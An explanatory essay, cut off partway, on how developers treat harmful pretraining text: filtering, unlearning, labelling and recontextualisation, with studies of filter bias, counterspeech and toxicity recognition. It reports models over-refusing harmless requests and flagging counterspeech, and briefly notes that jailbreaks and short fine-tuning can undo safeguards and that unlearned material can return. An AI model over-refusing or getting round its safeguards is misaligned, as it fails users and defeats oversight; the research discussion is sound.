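# Should AI models forget harmful content or keep it with context and correction?

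## Four ways to treat harmful training text

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. It learns to do this from a very large body of text, much of it from the public web. Some of that text is harmful, such as abuse aimed at whole peoples, instructions that would help someone build a weapon, and private details published without people's consent. The companies and research groups that train these models can leave harmful text in the training data, remove it before training, try to make the finished model forget it, or keep it with an explanation of what is wrong with it.

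The decision is difficult because training on harmful text can both help and harm. For example, training on hate speech may make a model better at spotting it but also better at writing it. Societies have faced a similar choice about their own records in truth commissions, archives of atrocity and the law on the right to be forgotten.

### How a language model is trained

Training starts with *pretraining*, the first and by far the largest stage. Software cuts the text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and the model has to predict each token from the ones before it. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* gives the example "Instead of turning left, she turned ___". The model's answer is a list of probabilities, one for every token in its vocabulary, and early in training the list is close to random. The training software compares it with the token that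 actually followed and computes a penalty, the *loss*:

loss = −log p(actual next token, given the preceding tokens)

If the model gave "right" a probability of 0.1, the loss is about 2.3 (using natural logarithms), and at a probability of 0.5 it is about 0.7. The model's *weights* are the billions of numbers that turn the preceding tokens into probabilities. The software shifts them slightly to lower the loss, then goes on to the next passage. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained small models, with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens.

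The loss formula has no term for whether a passage is true, decent or safe. Correctly predicting a slur lowers the loss just as correctly predicting a line of an encyclopaedia does, so a model can reproduce harmful text it was trained on.

A freshly pretrained model does little except continue text. In *post-training*, developers turn it into an assistant by training it on example conversations and rewarding the answers that people or automatic checks prefer. This is usually when they teach it to refuse harmful requests. *Fine-tuning* is any further training of an existing model on a smaller set of data. Anyone who has the model's weights can do it, including strangers if the developer publishes them.

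### Why there is no document to delete

A trained model consists of its weights and the code that runs them. The training documents stay in the developer's dataset, and OpenAI says its models "do not store or retain copies" of the data. Arithmetic supports much of this. *How much do language models memorize?* (2025) estimates that GPT-style models can store roughly 3.6 bits per weight. O'Brien and colleagues trained models on about 80 tokens per weight, which would leave less than a twentieth of a bit for each token, far too little to hold the text even in compressed form. The High Court in London reasoned similarly about an image generator in *Getty Images v Stability AI*. The judgment, quoted in Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025), compares about 220 terabytes of training images with 3.44 gigabytes of weights, a ratio of some 64,000 to one.

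But a model that cannot store all its training data can still store some of it. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026) distinguishes *memorisation*, where the weights hold a piece of training data in some form, from *extraction*, where the model writes it out. Researchers have extracted an entire Harry Potter novel, nearly word for word, from Llama 3.1 70B, whose weights Meta published. A week after the London judgment, a court in Munich held that OpenAI's models physically contained certain song lyrics, since a simple prompt could reproduce them (European Audiovisual Observatory, 2026). OpenAI's sentence is therefore too strong. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) states more accurately that models memorise portions of their training data, but far from all of it.

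Deleting harmful text is still difficult. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) point out in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* that a developer can remove a document from the training set before training. Nobody can do the same to the weights, because a single training example isn't stored in any one place there. Much of what a model can produce also doesn't come from any single document. In their example, an image model may still draw something very like Spiderman even if every copyrighted picture of him is removed from the training data. A stereotype that runs through thousands of forum posts is hard to remove for the same reason.

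### Four examples

Harmful text is a broad category, and four examples give an idea of how little its members need have in common.

Suppose an anonymous forum user calls an ethnic minority vermin and says that someone should drive them out. The post harms members of the minority who read it and those whose neighbours come to believe it. A model that learns to write this way can direct the same abuse at a user in a private conversation. Apart from showing what such posts look like, the post contains hardly any information worth keeping.

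A scientific article describes a laboratory technique that makes a virus spread more easily. It insults nobody, and its authors may well have published it to help vaccine designers. It leads to harm only if someone uses the technique, and the people harmed are those who catch the virus, who have no connection to the article. This harm is unlikely in any given case but could be enormous.

One real example, from the web data used in *Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025), is the caption of an atrocity photograph. In 1920 a mob in Duluth, Minnesota, lynched three Black men, and a photograph of their bodies became a postcard. The caption describes where the bodies are and adds that postcards of lynchings were popular souvenirs. Repeating it without comment puts the dead men on display again, in front of their descendants and other Black readers. But the caption is also a historical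 record, and removing it harms people too, because ignorance of a lynching helps those who would rather deny it.

Lastly, an old newspaper notice announces the auction of a named private person's home to pay debts. The notice was accurate and lawful when it appeared, and the person settled the debts long ago. The harm falls on one person, when an employer or landlord asks a chatbot about the name. OpenAI concedes that ChatGPT's answers may sometimes include personal information about people whose details appear many times on the public internet, so the risk probably grows if other sites have copied the notice.

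### The four options

Leaving the text in takes no extra work during pretraining and loses no information, but it requires more work later, in post-training and in the filters that check requests and answers while the model is in use. These measures suppress what the model learned from the text without removing it. As Maini and colleagues put it, "alignment is not unlearning", where alignment is the work of making a model behave as its developers intend. According to O'Brien and colleagues, several hundred steps of fine-tuning or fewer have been enough to undo existing safeguards, a step being one update of the weights. The decision to leave the text in is much harder to reverse, because only a new training run without the text is certain to remove its effect on the weights.

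*Filtering* removes harmful documents from the dataset before pretraining, while they are still separate items that a program can find. The practice is common. OpenAI's *GPT 6 Astra EU AI Act Public Summary of Training Content* lists safety filtering alongside quality filtering and the removal of duplicates, and OpenAI says elsewhere that the material it removes includes hate speech, adult content, spam and sites that aggregate personal information. Such a filter should catch the forum post, but it would probably miss the debt notice because the notice is in a respectable newspaper's archive.

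Filtering takes little computation compared with training. O'Brien and colleagues first ran a simple search for suspicious words and passed only the documents it flagged to a *classifier*, a program that sorts text into categories. The classifier used an estimated 0.83% of the computation that training took, and the whole filtering run lasted about a day and a half on 80 of Nvidia's H100 chips. The larger drawback is that filtering also removes useful material. *ConceptGuard* (2026) notes that filtering out a dual-use concept, one with both harmful and beneficial applications, removes its benign uses as well. Removing a paper on a virus, for example, also removes information that could help a vaccine designer. A developer who has removed too much can put the material back by fine-tuning, but an outsider who has both the weights and the text can do the same against the developer's wishes.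 A developer who has removed too little has to retrain the model or use unlearning.

*Unlearning* changes a model after training so that it behaves as if it had not learned certain material. It is the natural choice when someone discovers a problem or demands a removal only after the model has been trained. The person in the debt notice would most likely complain about a model that already exists, perhaps under Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which gives people a right, with exceptions, to have companies delete their personal data. Bogen and colleagues observe that how far this right applies to a trained model is still in dispute.

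The strictest standard is *exact unlearning*. In *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) define it as producing weights that follow the same probability distribution as those of a model retrained on everything except the unwanted text. The definition compares distributions because training involves chance, so two runs on identical data end with different weights. Retraining from scratch meets the standard by definition, but it is often too expensive for the largest models, especially if thousands of people send removal requests. A developer could lower the cost by collecting requests and retraining once for many of them.

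Most unlearning methods adjust the existing weights so that the model predicts the unwanted text badly but still predicts other text well. This takes far less computation than retraining from scratch, but it doesn't prove that the material is gone. Xu and colleagues distinguish between deleting a record, blocking an answer and changing the weights, and none of these alone shows that the record no longer influences the model. *ConceptGuard* treats unlearning only as a candidate solution because current methods may just hide the material. If so, a little further training can bring it back, an effect known as *relearning*.

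*Retention with context* also changes the dataset, but adds to it instead of removing text as filtering does. The lightest form adds only a label. Maini and colleagues inserted a special marker at random points in passages that their classifiers had rated unsafe. The model learns to associate the marker with such passages, and software can later steer the output away from text that makes the marker likely. *Recontextualisation* goes further by rewriting the harmful text to keep its facts and explain the harm. In Maini and colleagues' version of the Duluth caption, a child asks about a postcard, and a parent gently explains what lynchings were and how they were connected to racism.

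Another model has to write the explanations. Maini and colleagues generated more than 100 billion tokens of rewritten text. Rewriting can make the text less accurate. The opening of the Duluth conversation that they print omits the year, the city and the number of dead, and it describes the victims hanging from trees, which the caption does not mention. An accurate rewrite of the virus paper poses the opposite problem, because a method that is preserved intact is as usable as before, whatever warnings surround it. A developer can revise the explanations for the next model, but in the current one, facts and commentary are stored in the same weights, so removing a fact means unlearning it.

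Developers can also combine these options. Maini and colleagues filter, rewrite and label text in one programme, and *DETER* (2026) combines filtering with a procedure that suppresses learning about a topic during pretraining.

### Recognition, reproduction and attack success rate

*Recognition* is a model's ability to tell harmful content from harmless content. *Reproduction* is a model's output of harmful content, whether or not anyone asked for it.

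Researchers often measure reproduction on request by the *attack success rate*, the share of harmful requests that a model carries out. If a model complies with 30 of 200 such requests, its attack success rate is 15%. If the developer changes the training and the new model complies with 12 of the 200, the rate falls to 6%.

Such figures can only be interpreted alongside the test that produced them. Cleverly disguised requests produce a higher rate than blunt ones. The judge, now often another language model, has to decide what counts as success, which is hard when a model agrees to explain the virus technique but gets it wrong. A model that refused everything would have a rate of zero but be useless, so Maini and colleagues also count refusals of harmless requests that sound harmful. The rate also doesn't measure whether a model can tell harmful requests from harmless ones. The model in the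 example refused 188 requests after its retraining, but it might have refused 188 harmless ones as well.

### Forget or keep?

The case for forgetting is that refusals can be bypassed. Users keep finding *jailbreaks*, prompts that get a model to do what its post-training taught it to refuse. EleutherAI, the research group that led the *Deep Ignorance* study, argues in an article of the same name that even a fully jailbroken model is unlikely to help if it doesn't know the dangerous material. This argument is strongest when the material is hard to find elsewhere. Someone who already has a paper on a dangerous virus can paste it into the prompt, which makes the model's ignorance much less protective.

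One argument for keeping harmful text is that assistants need to handle harmful content when they encounter it. Wang, Finlayson and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate)*, argue that removing high-risk text altogether limits a model's ability to recognise harmful content and respond to it properly. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), though itself a work on filtering, raises the same concern that a model might need some knowledge of undesired material to refuse it. Maini and colleagues also worry about losing historical knowledge, and want a model to learn about the Holocaust together with its consequences.

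These two arguments may apply to different kinds of text. O'Brien and colleagues speculate that filtering works for *knowledge*, the precise facts or procedures that come from a small number of documents. A *propensity*, such as a tendency to insult people or to go along with harmful requests, requires no precise knowledge, and they think exposure to bad examples might help there. If they are right, the virus paper should be filtered out and the forum post should perhaps stay, suitably labelled. The lynching caption and the debt notice are harder to place because both consist of precise facts, but the reasons for forgetting one are reasons for remembering the other.

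## Harmful text and text about harm

The forum post from the previous section calls an ethnic minority vermin. If a witness tells a court that a crowd shouted "vermin" before attacking a family, the transcript contains the same word. Philosophers of language would say that the poster *uses* the word and the witness *mentions* it. Someone who mentions a word is talking about the word itself or reporting that somebody else said it. *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) gives a harmless example: "Bananas have a peel" uses the word, while "Dan said 'Bananas'" mentions it.

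A harmful statement has the same wording whether it is used or mentioned, so a program can only tell the two apart by the surrounding words. A developer who wants a model to learn from the transcript but not from the post needs a filter that can do this.

### Four hard cases

The distinction best fits *counterspeech*, which means replies that challenge hateful or false claims. In the data that Gligorić and colleagues used, one reply to the statement "Jews are born greedy" explains that the charge comes from medieval stereotypes. Across 1,826 pairs of statements and replies, the longest run of words shared by both averaged 3.44 words. People writing informally often leave out the quotation marks that would show they are mentioning something.

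A historian who reprints a propaganda leaflet is also mentioning its words rather than asserting them, but the leaflet may run for pages before the commentary starts. A program that examines text in short pieces will find some that contain only propaganda. An extremist can also easily abuse this format by posting the same leaflet under a line about its historical interest.

A survivor's account of a beating is only partly mention, because the survivor may quote what the attackers said but also describes the violence in plain words and means them. The account differs from a threat in its purpose. *Towards Safer Pretraining* (Mendu, Yenala and colleagues, 2025) therefore sorts web pages by intent. *Toxic* pages promote harm, *topical* pages discuss it (such as a news report on a riot or a guide to recovering from addiction), and the rest are *safe*.

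Harm-reduction advice for drug users is difficult even for this scheme. A page on avoiding an overdose names drugs and doses and gives instructions, and some of the same information might appear on an enthusiast's page. Quoting an insult takes away much of its force, but the virus paper and the debt notice can do just as much harm when quoted. The distinction between harmful text and text about harm therefore helps mainly with the forum post and the lynching caption.

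### How a filter decides

The filters that use the least computing power don't analyze a page's text. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) describes RefinedWeb, a dataset of web text whose developers first filtered pages by address alone. They dropped pages from a list of 4.6 million blocked domains and scored addresses for suspicious words. A method like this could easily drop a support site for abuse survivors because of its name and keep a hateful comment on a newspaper's site.

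Word lists search the text itself, and they can't distinguish using a word from mentioning it. The developers of C4, a large dataset of web pages collected in 2019, removed every page that contained any word on the "List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, or Otherwise Bad Words". Its compilers had made the list to keep such words out of a search engine's automatic suggestions. Little is lost if a search box fails to suggest "sex education", but removing every page with the word "sex" loses much more.

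A classifier could in principle tell harmful text from text about harm, because it scores a whole passage. But it learns from human labels, and annotators often have to say whether a text *contains* hateful language, which is true even of a text that only quotes it. *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu, Pathak and colleagues, 2021) describes two further distortions. Annotators who don't know African American English misjudge it as toxic, and because so much abuse targets minorities, words for those groups appear disproportionately in the toxic examples. A classifier trained on these labels learns to associate words like "gay" and "Muslim" with toxicity.

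The developer then has to choose how suspicious a text must be before the filter removes it. *Recall* is the share of harmful texts that a filter catches, and *precision* is the share of the texts it flags that are harmful. Developers who worry most about harm favour recall. Maini and colleagues, for example, scored each text with two classifiers and kept the score that rated it more harmful. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports on a keyword filter, meant to remove text about AI, that flagged 9.3% of the pretraining data. The filter was built for an experiment, and the paper describes the approach as likely unsuitable for production.

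A filter that catches most toxic pages can remove more harmless pages than toxic ones, because most web pages are harmless. Mendu and colleagues estimate that 4.1% of pages in Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, are toxic. Suppose a filter catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 5% of the others. Out of 1,000 pages, it would remove about 37 toxic ones and 48 harmless ones.

### Whose text disappears

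In April 2021, *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues) gave an early look at what a filter removes by comparing C4 with a version made without its word list. The list had removed about 30 million of 395 million pages, but 42 billion of 198 billion tokens. The removed pages were on average more than three times as long as those that stayed, presumably because a long page has more chances to contain a listed word. Long documents such as court judgments and history chapters would therefore be more likely to be removed.

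When Dodge and colleagues grouped 100,000 of the removed pages by topic, only 31% fell into largely sexual groups. Others concerned medicine, science, law and politics. The list was most likely to remove pages that mentioned a sexual orientation. In a sample of 50, 22% of the pages mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" were inoffensive or non-sexual. The list also removed 42% of pages in African American English and 32% in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% in White-aligned English. These figures are approximate because a statistical model trained on tweets guessed each page's dialect, but its errors alone are unlikely to explain such a wide gap. Dodge and colleagues recommended against using blocklists on web text at all.

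Two other studies from 2021 tested the effect on models. In one, Xu and colleagues applied several *detoxification* methods, which make a trained model's output less toxic, to GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. They measured *perplexity*, the exponential of the average loss, which rises as predictions get worse. One method multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on harmless tweets in White-aligned English and by 4.3 on harmless tweets that mentioned minorities.

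Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, trained models with 1.4 billion weights on versions of C4 from which they had removed pages that scored too high on Perspective API, a widely used toxicity classifier. Their strictest filter kept 22% of the pages. The filtered models produced less toxic text but were worse at predicting text about minorities. The unfiltered model predicted text about male and female actors almost equally well, but filtering raised the loss more for text about female actors. People who reviewed the filtered models' output judged most of the passages that Perspective API still rated as very likely toxic to be harmless. The word "gay" appeared in 30% of the most strictly filtered model's passages that scored above 0.5.

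These models are small and old, and few developers would discard 78% of their data to reduce toxicity. It is hard to find out what developers do instead. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2025) surveyed 55 technical reports on language models and found eight approaches. Some developers select trusted sources, pages that a site's users have recommended, or text that resembles high-quality text. Others use toxicity classifiers, word lists, blocked addresses or human reviewers, and some refer only to an internal safety policy. The reports on GPT-4, Claude and DeepSeek-V3 mentioned no strategy. The paper concludes that developers now disclose less than they did a few years ago, and that interest has moved to safety measures applied after pretraining.

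They also ran seven filters on samples of Common Crawl and counted how many mentions of named people each one removed. The C4 word list removed 4.2% of mentions of Western women and 2.3% of mentions of Western men. For people from formerly colonised countries or minorities, it removed 3% for women and 1.6% for men. The four other filters aimed at harmful language removed less than 1% of mentions in every group, and the share was at least as large for women as for men of the same origin. Pornography explains part of the gap, since "pornographic actor" was the most common occupation among the Western women whose mentions were removed. Filters based on similarity to high-quality text removed far more mentions, and more of men than of women, but were poor at finding harm. One discarded 45% of all sentences but kept 69% of those the other filters had flagged.

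### The audit of June 2026

Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, extended this work to *guardrails*, models that check requests and answers while an assistant is in use. They ran three guardrails and four pretraining filters on the same sentences from Common Crawl, all of which mentioned a gender or a region of origin. The guardrails were made by Meta, Alibaba and an academic group. The filters were the C4 word list, a second list of mostly racist and misogynist slurs, and two classifiers.

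Two of the guardrails agreed with the C4 word list nearly as often as with each other. The measure was Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. The academic group's guardrail and Alibaba's had a kappa of 0.60 with each other and about 0.50 with the word list, so much of the text these models flag seems to contain sexual vocabulary.

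The word list and all three guardrails flagged mentions of transgender people about one and a half times as often as mentions of cisgender people, and mentions of women more often than mentions of men. Central America stood out most, with Meta's guardrail flagging 96% of the sentences that mentioned it, against 26% for other regions. But these rates cover only sentences that at least one of the four filters had already flagged, so they don't show what share of all writing about Central America a filter would remove. The comparison also doesn't separate bias against a group from differences in the kind of page that mentions it. If many of the flagged sentences came from escort advertisements, a fair filter might produce similar figures.

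To check whether the flags were justified, the researchers asked two linguistics undergraduates, both interns on the project, to decide whether to remove each of 500 sentences. The students could also note what harm might come from keeping or removing a sentence. They would have kept 88.5% of what the filters flagged and 91.3% of what the guardrails flagged.

These percentages probably exaggerate the error rate on the web, because the researchers chose many sentences on which the systems disagreed. The students also disagreed fairly often. They gave the same answer for 85% of the sentences, but their kappa was only 0.46. By the formula above, they would have agreed on about 72% by chance, since both wanted to keep most sentences.

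Their written reasons are more informative than the totals. The researchers sorted them into categories and paired those that concerned the same subject:

| Subject | Harm of keeping | Sentences | Harm of removing | Sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex work | Treats sex workers as goods | 41 | Makes sex workers invisible | 22 |
| Race | Objectifies people by race | 32 | Leaves a group unrepresented | 37 |
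| Politics | Spreads slanted framing | 17 | Loses a political viewpoint | 54 |
| Risk | Invites dangerous behaviour | 35 | Loses practical information | 76 |
| Hate | Spreads hate or discrimination | 14 | Loses first-person testimony | 16 |

In the risk category, an advertisement for cannabis sweets counted as an invitation to take drugs, while a description of how doctors examine warts counted as health information worth keeping. In the sex-work category, the examples of text to remove include an advertisement for webcam performers, but an advertisement for call girls in Hyderabad is among the examples to keep. It is difficult to state a rule that separates these two advertisements.

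Stranisci and colleagues also found harm that the filters had missed. Meta's guardrail flagged some sentences that had passed all four filters, about a third of them for privacy. None of the four filters checks for private information such as the debt notice.

### Counterspeech and reclaimed slurs

Counterspeech is a more direct test of use and mention, because every flag on a genuine reply is an error. In 2024 Gligorić and colleagues asked GPT-4 whether replies to hate speech used or mentioned hateful language, and it mistook 20% of the mentions for use. When they asked only whether the text was hate speech, it wrongly flagged 8.9% of the replies, and Perspective API's toxicity score wrongly flagged 20%. GPT-4 flagged 12% of replies to hatred of Jews but about 1% of replies to hatred of women. It also flagged 25% of the replies to misinformation that contained quotation marks and 10% of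 those that didn't, even though quotation marks should make mentions easier to recognize. This may be because people quote the most extreme statements word for word.

Researchers now routinely test whether models mistake text about harm for harmful text. *SEAHateCheck* (2026), a set of tests for Southeast Asian languages, includes harmless sentences that quote or oppose hate. In a related error, models sometimes refuse to rewrite a hateful message in neutral language. *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models* (2026) found that the messages they refused were generally more toxic than average, and therefore more in need of rewriting.

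Attempts to fix the problem with better definitions have had mixed results. *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (Melis, Lapesa and Assenmacher, 2025) tested three fairly small models with hate speech definitions of varying detail. More detail sometimes reduced false alarms and sometimes reduced missed hate speech, but the effects were not consistent across models.

Reclaimed slurs are harder still, because the speaker really is using the word, but as a sign of pride or friendship. In November 2026, *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang) tested eight systems on 300 posts that members of the affected communities had labelled. None of the systems reliably agreed with the communities, and all did worst on language reclaimed by Black speakers. Adding definitions to the prompt changed the models' explanations more than their decisions. Most of the systems were from 2024, so today's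 best models may well do better.

### Does filtering silence victims?

Critics of filtering can combine these findings into a broader argument:

1. People who testify about abuse, study it or oppose it often have to repeat its words.
2. Filters judge text largely by its words.
3. Filters therefore remove the accounts of victims and their defenders along with the abuse.
4. A model learns about people from the text that remains.
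5. A filtered model therefore knows less about the victims of abuse and serves them worse.

There is good evidence that counterspeech repeats what it opposes, though many survivors' accounts contain no word that would trigger a filter. Word lists flag text by its words by design, and many classifiers do so in practice. The evidence about victims' accounts is the weakest. The studies mostly counted dialects, names and mentions of identity, which are poor substitutes for testimony, and only the 16 sentences in the 2026 audit come close to it. The effect on models is well supported, but mainly for small models from 2021. "Silence" is too strong a word for filtering, because a filtered page stays online and is missing only from the model, whereas a platform that deletes footage of war crimes may destroy the only public copy.

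Defenders of filtering reply that these problems come from bad filters. Welbl and colleagues wrote that less biased classifiers might avoid the trade-off, and there is evidence that they can reduce it. When Gligorić and colleagues explained to GPT-4 the difference between using hateful language and mentioning it, gave it examples and had it reason step by step, its false alarms on replies to hate speech fell from 8.9% to 1.6%. The share of real hate speech it caught fell only from 80% to 78%.

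But a filter has to process billions of pages, so developers usually need something much cheaper than having a leading model reason about each one. Mendu and colleagues trained a small classifier on labels from GPT-4o. It did very well on sexual content, with a precision of 0.92 and a recall of 0.88. On hate and violence the figures were 0.59 and 0.44, so about four in ten of its flags were wrong and it missed more than half of the toxic pages. Across all categories, most of its false alarms were pages that only reported harm. Such pages are common. The researchers estimate that 6.8% of C4 is topical and only 2.1% toxic. Two-stage filters like the one in *Deep Ignorance* should bring cheap filtering closer to the accuracy of a leading model, and falling prices will help too.

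Better classifiers will not solve every case, because the text sometimes lacks the information needed to classify it. Chance and Chang relied on labels from annotators who had been told to assume that the author belonged to the group. A page copied from the web often doesn't show who wrote it, and without knowing that, even a perfect reader could not tell some reclaimed slurs from insults. In other cases readers disagree, as the two students did. A classifier can then apply a rule consistently, but the developer still has to decide whether the advertisement from Hyderabad should stay.

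## Recognising harm and reproducing it

The effect of a filter's mistakes depends on whether harmful text teaches a model to recognise harm, to reproduce it, or both, so researchers have to measure the two abilities separately.

### How to measure the two abilities

A perfect recogniser would return the correct probability that a text is harmful. Researchers instead measure how often a model agrees with labels that people have given to a set of texts. They can ask the model directly, usually after showing it a few solved examples, or fine-tune it on labelled texts first. They can also train a *linear probe*, a simple classifier that predicts the label from the model's internal activations. A probe may work when asking the model fails, because a model can represent a distinction without using it in its answers.

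Reproduction is the probability that the model's output is harmful, averaged over a given set of prompts. Researchers estimate it by letting the model continue the prompts and scoring the results automatically. Toxicity research has usually used Perspective API for the scoring.

Researchers can use the ToxiGen dataset to test both recognition and reproduction. It contains hateful and harmless statements about 13 groups, including ethnic minorities and disabled people. To test recognition, they ask a model whether each statement is hateful, and a high score is good. They can also have the model continue the statements to test reproduction, in which case a high toxicity score is bad.

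### What Bayes' rule implies

In theory, a model that can write both harmful and harmless text can also tell them apart. Let x be a text, and suppose the model can compute how probable x is as the work of a harmful writer and as the work of a harmless one. Bayes' rule turns these two probabilities into a classifier:

P(harmful | x) = P(x | harmful) P(harmful) / [P(x | harmful) P(harmful) + P(x | harmless) P(harmless)]

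Suppose 4% of texts are harmful, and a hateful writer is 1,000 times as likely as an ordinary one to write the forum post about vermin. The odds that the post is harmful are then 1,000 × 0.04/0.96, or about 42 to 1, a probability of about 98%.

Krause, Gotmare and colleagues (2020), in *GeDi*, used a small model's ability to write toxic text to steer a larger model away from it. They trained the small model to write toxic or non-toxic text depending on a label, then used Bayes' rule to compute how likely each possible next token was to belong to non-toxic text. They used these probabilities to guide the larger model, GPT-2, as it chose each token.

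An ordinary language model can't serve as this classifier without some help. Its training text has no labels, so it learns all kinds of writing as one mixture, and the prompt has to indicate which kind is meant. Its probabilities are also only estimates. Krause and colleagues note that classifiers built from generators generally do worse than purpose-built ones when training data is plentiful. They added a term to the loss that rewarded correct classification, which made their model better at classifying text but worse at predicting it. *The Generative AI Paradox* (2023) found a similar gap in the models of its time, which often outperformed people at producing text and images but did worse at answering questions about them.

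In theory, a model can recognise abuse without being able to produce it. A classifier only needs to estimate how many times as likely a hateful writer is to write a given text as other writers are. A common insult and a bizarre one that almost nobody would write may both be 1,000 times as likely from a hateful writer, and would then get the same score. The score doesn't show which insult people actually write, so the classifier can't produce realistic abuse by itself.

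But a language model can already write fluently, and Bayes' rule also works in the other direction:

P(x | harmful) is proportional to P(x) × P(harmful | x)

Someone with a fluent model and a good classifier could therefore generate many passages and keep those the classifier flags. This would soon produce insults, but hardly ever a working laboratory method that the model had never learned. Combining recognition with fluency is therefore much more dangerous for hate speech than for the virus paper.

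### What toxicity filters did in 2023

In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023), Longpre, Yauney and colleagues measured how filtering affects a model's ability to recognise harmful text and its ability to reproduce it. They trained 28 models with 1.5 billion weights each on different selections from two datasets, C4 (without its usual word-list filter) and the Pile, which combines 22 sources such as web pages, books and research papers. For the toxicity experiments, they removed documents that scored above a threshold on Perspective API. They then fine-tuned each model on labelled examples to test recognition, and had it continue prompts to test reproduction.

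The table gives their results for C4, as average percentage changes from the model trained on the full dataset.

| Documents removed | Data left | Recognition | Toxic output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least toxic (score below 0.06) | 92.2% | +1.4% | +15.6% |
| None | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| Score above 0.95 | 97.7% | −0.7% | 0 |
| Score above 0.9 | 94.9% | −0.9% | −9.0% |
| Score above 0.7 | 85.8% | −1.6% | −23.8% |
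| Score above 0.5 | 75.8% | −1.8% | −35.0% |
| Score above 0.3 | 60.8% | −5.2% | −52.1% |
| Any word on the C4 list | 78.6% | −1.8% | −25.6% |

Recognition and toxic output both fell as the filter became stricter, and the pattern was the same on the Pile. But toxic output fell far more. A threshold of 0.7 reduced toxic output by almost a quarter and recognition by less than 2%, which many developers would consider a good trade-off.

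Losses on difficult material were larger than the average. With the strictest filter, the recognition score fell only from 91.1 to 90.2 on ToxiGen, but from 84.2 to 75.6 on the last round of DynaHate, a dataset of examples designed to be hard for classifiers. A moderator who relies on the model for borderline posts would care more about the DynaHate result.

Filtered models are also trained on less text, which could make them worse at everything. The smaller amount of text can't be the whole explanation, because removing the least toxic 8% of C4 improved recognition. Removing code and mathematics, about 19% of the Pile, left recognition almost unchanged (+0.2%), while removing books, only 7% of the Pile, lowered it by 1.3%. Books had the most toxic language of any part of the Pile, but also some of its best writing.

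The figures for toxic output deserve more caution. Perspective API selected the documents to remove and then scored the output's toxicity, so its mistakes affected both steps. For example, if it wrongly rates a dialect as toxic, the filter removes text in that dialect, and the model seems less toxic because it no longer writes that way. The recognition tests used human labels, so they don't have this problem.

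Longpre and colleagues concluded that during pretraining, developers should prioritise a model's ability to recognise toxic text, because they can reduce toxic output afterwards by other means. This advice assumes that pretraining on a lot of toxic text doesn't make toxic output much harder to reduce, and two years later another group reported that it made it easier.

### The 4chan experiment

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, trained models with about 1 billion weights on C4 and added posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for its abusive language. They raised the share of 4chan posts from 0 to 25% in steps of 5 percentage points. The amount of C4 text stayed the same, so the total training text grew from 20.1 billion to 25.7 billion tokens. They trained each version twice to reduce the effect of chance.

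#### Entangled features

They expect a benefit because of how models represent ideas. As a model processes text, it turns each token into long lists of numbers, which one can picture as arrows in a space with many dimensions. A property of the text, such as being toxic or being in French, often corresponds to a direction in this space. Researchers call such a property a *feature*. A model has to represent more features than it has dimensions, so some directions must overlap.

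Li and colleagues define the *entanglement* of a feature as its largest overlap with any other feature:

Eᵢ = max over j ≠ i of |vᵢ · vⱼ|

Here vᵢ is an arrow of length 1 in the direction of feature i, so the dot product of two such arrows is the cosine of the angle between them. The cosine is 0 for arrows at right angles, 1 for arrows that point the same way, and −1 for arrows that point in opposite directions. The definition uses the absolute value because opposite arrows are just as entangled as arrows that point the same way.

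Entanglement matters because developers can *steer* a model by shifting its internal numbers along a direction while it writes. If the directions for toxicity and some harmless feature had a cosine of 0.8, moving the model one unit away from toxicity would also move it 0.8 units away from the harmless feature, which would damage ordinary writing.

Some entanglement is unavoidable. For N features in M dimensions, a result called the Welch bound says that the largest entanglement is at least

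√[(N − M) / ((N − 1) M)]

With 12 features in 4 dimensions, this is √(8/44), or about 0.43. Counting gives the same number. Twelve arrows have 144 dot products, including each arrow's with itself, and in 4 dimensions the squares of these must add up to at least 144/4 = 36. The 12 pairings of an arrow with itself contribute 12. The squares of the other 132 must therefore add up to at least 24, an average of 0.18 each, so at least one pair has an absolute cosine of about 0.43 or more. Strictly, this is a minimum for the most entangled feature. The paper also treats it as a minimum for the average, which is a further step.

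The group tested the idea by training tiny models with 4 dimensions on strings from three simple processes. Each process cycled through the same four symbols in its own way, giving 12 features in total. The group then varied how much text one of the processes contributed. Typical entanglement was around 0.8, nearly twice the theoretical minimum. The rare process's features were more entangled than the others at first, but they approached the others' level when the models saw more examples of that process.

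By analogy, a model trained on cleaned text sees little toxicity and may represent it along a direction shared with unrelated ideas. The evidence for the larger models is less direct. The group trained linear probes on ToxiGen at every *attention head*, one of the many small components that pass information between tokens. On average, probes on the model trained with 25% 4chan posts were only about one percentage point more accurate than probes on the clean model. That model also had more heads with especially high accuracy, which is more useful because steering changes those heads. When the researchers asked the models whether texts were toxic, accuracy also rose with the share of 4chan posts.

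#### Clean data against 10% 4chan

The main comparison is between the clean model and the one with 10% 4chan posts. The group tried several ways of making both less toxic: adding an instruction to the prompt, steering 30 attention heads at three strengths, fine-tuning on example conversations, and *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers to make the preferred one more probable. Perspective API scored the output's toxicity from 0 to 100. The group also measured the loss on ordinary web text to see whether the models still predicted it well.

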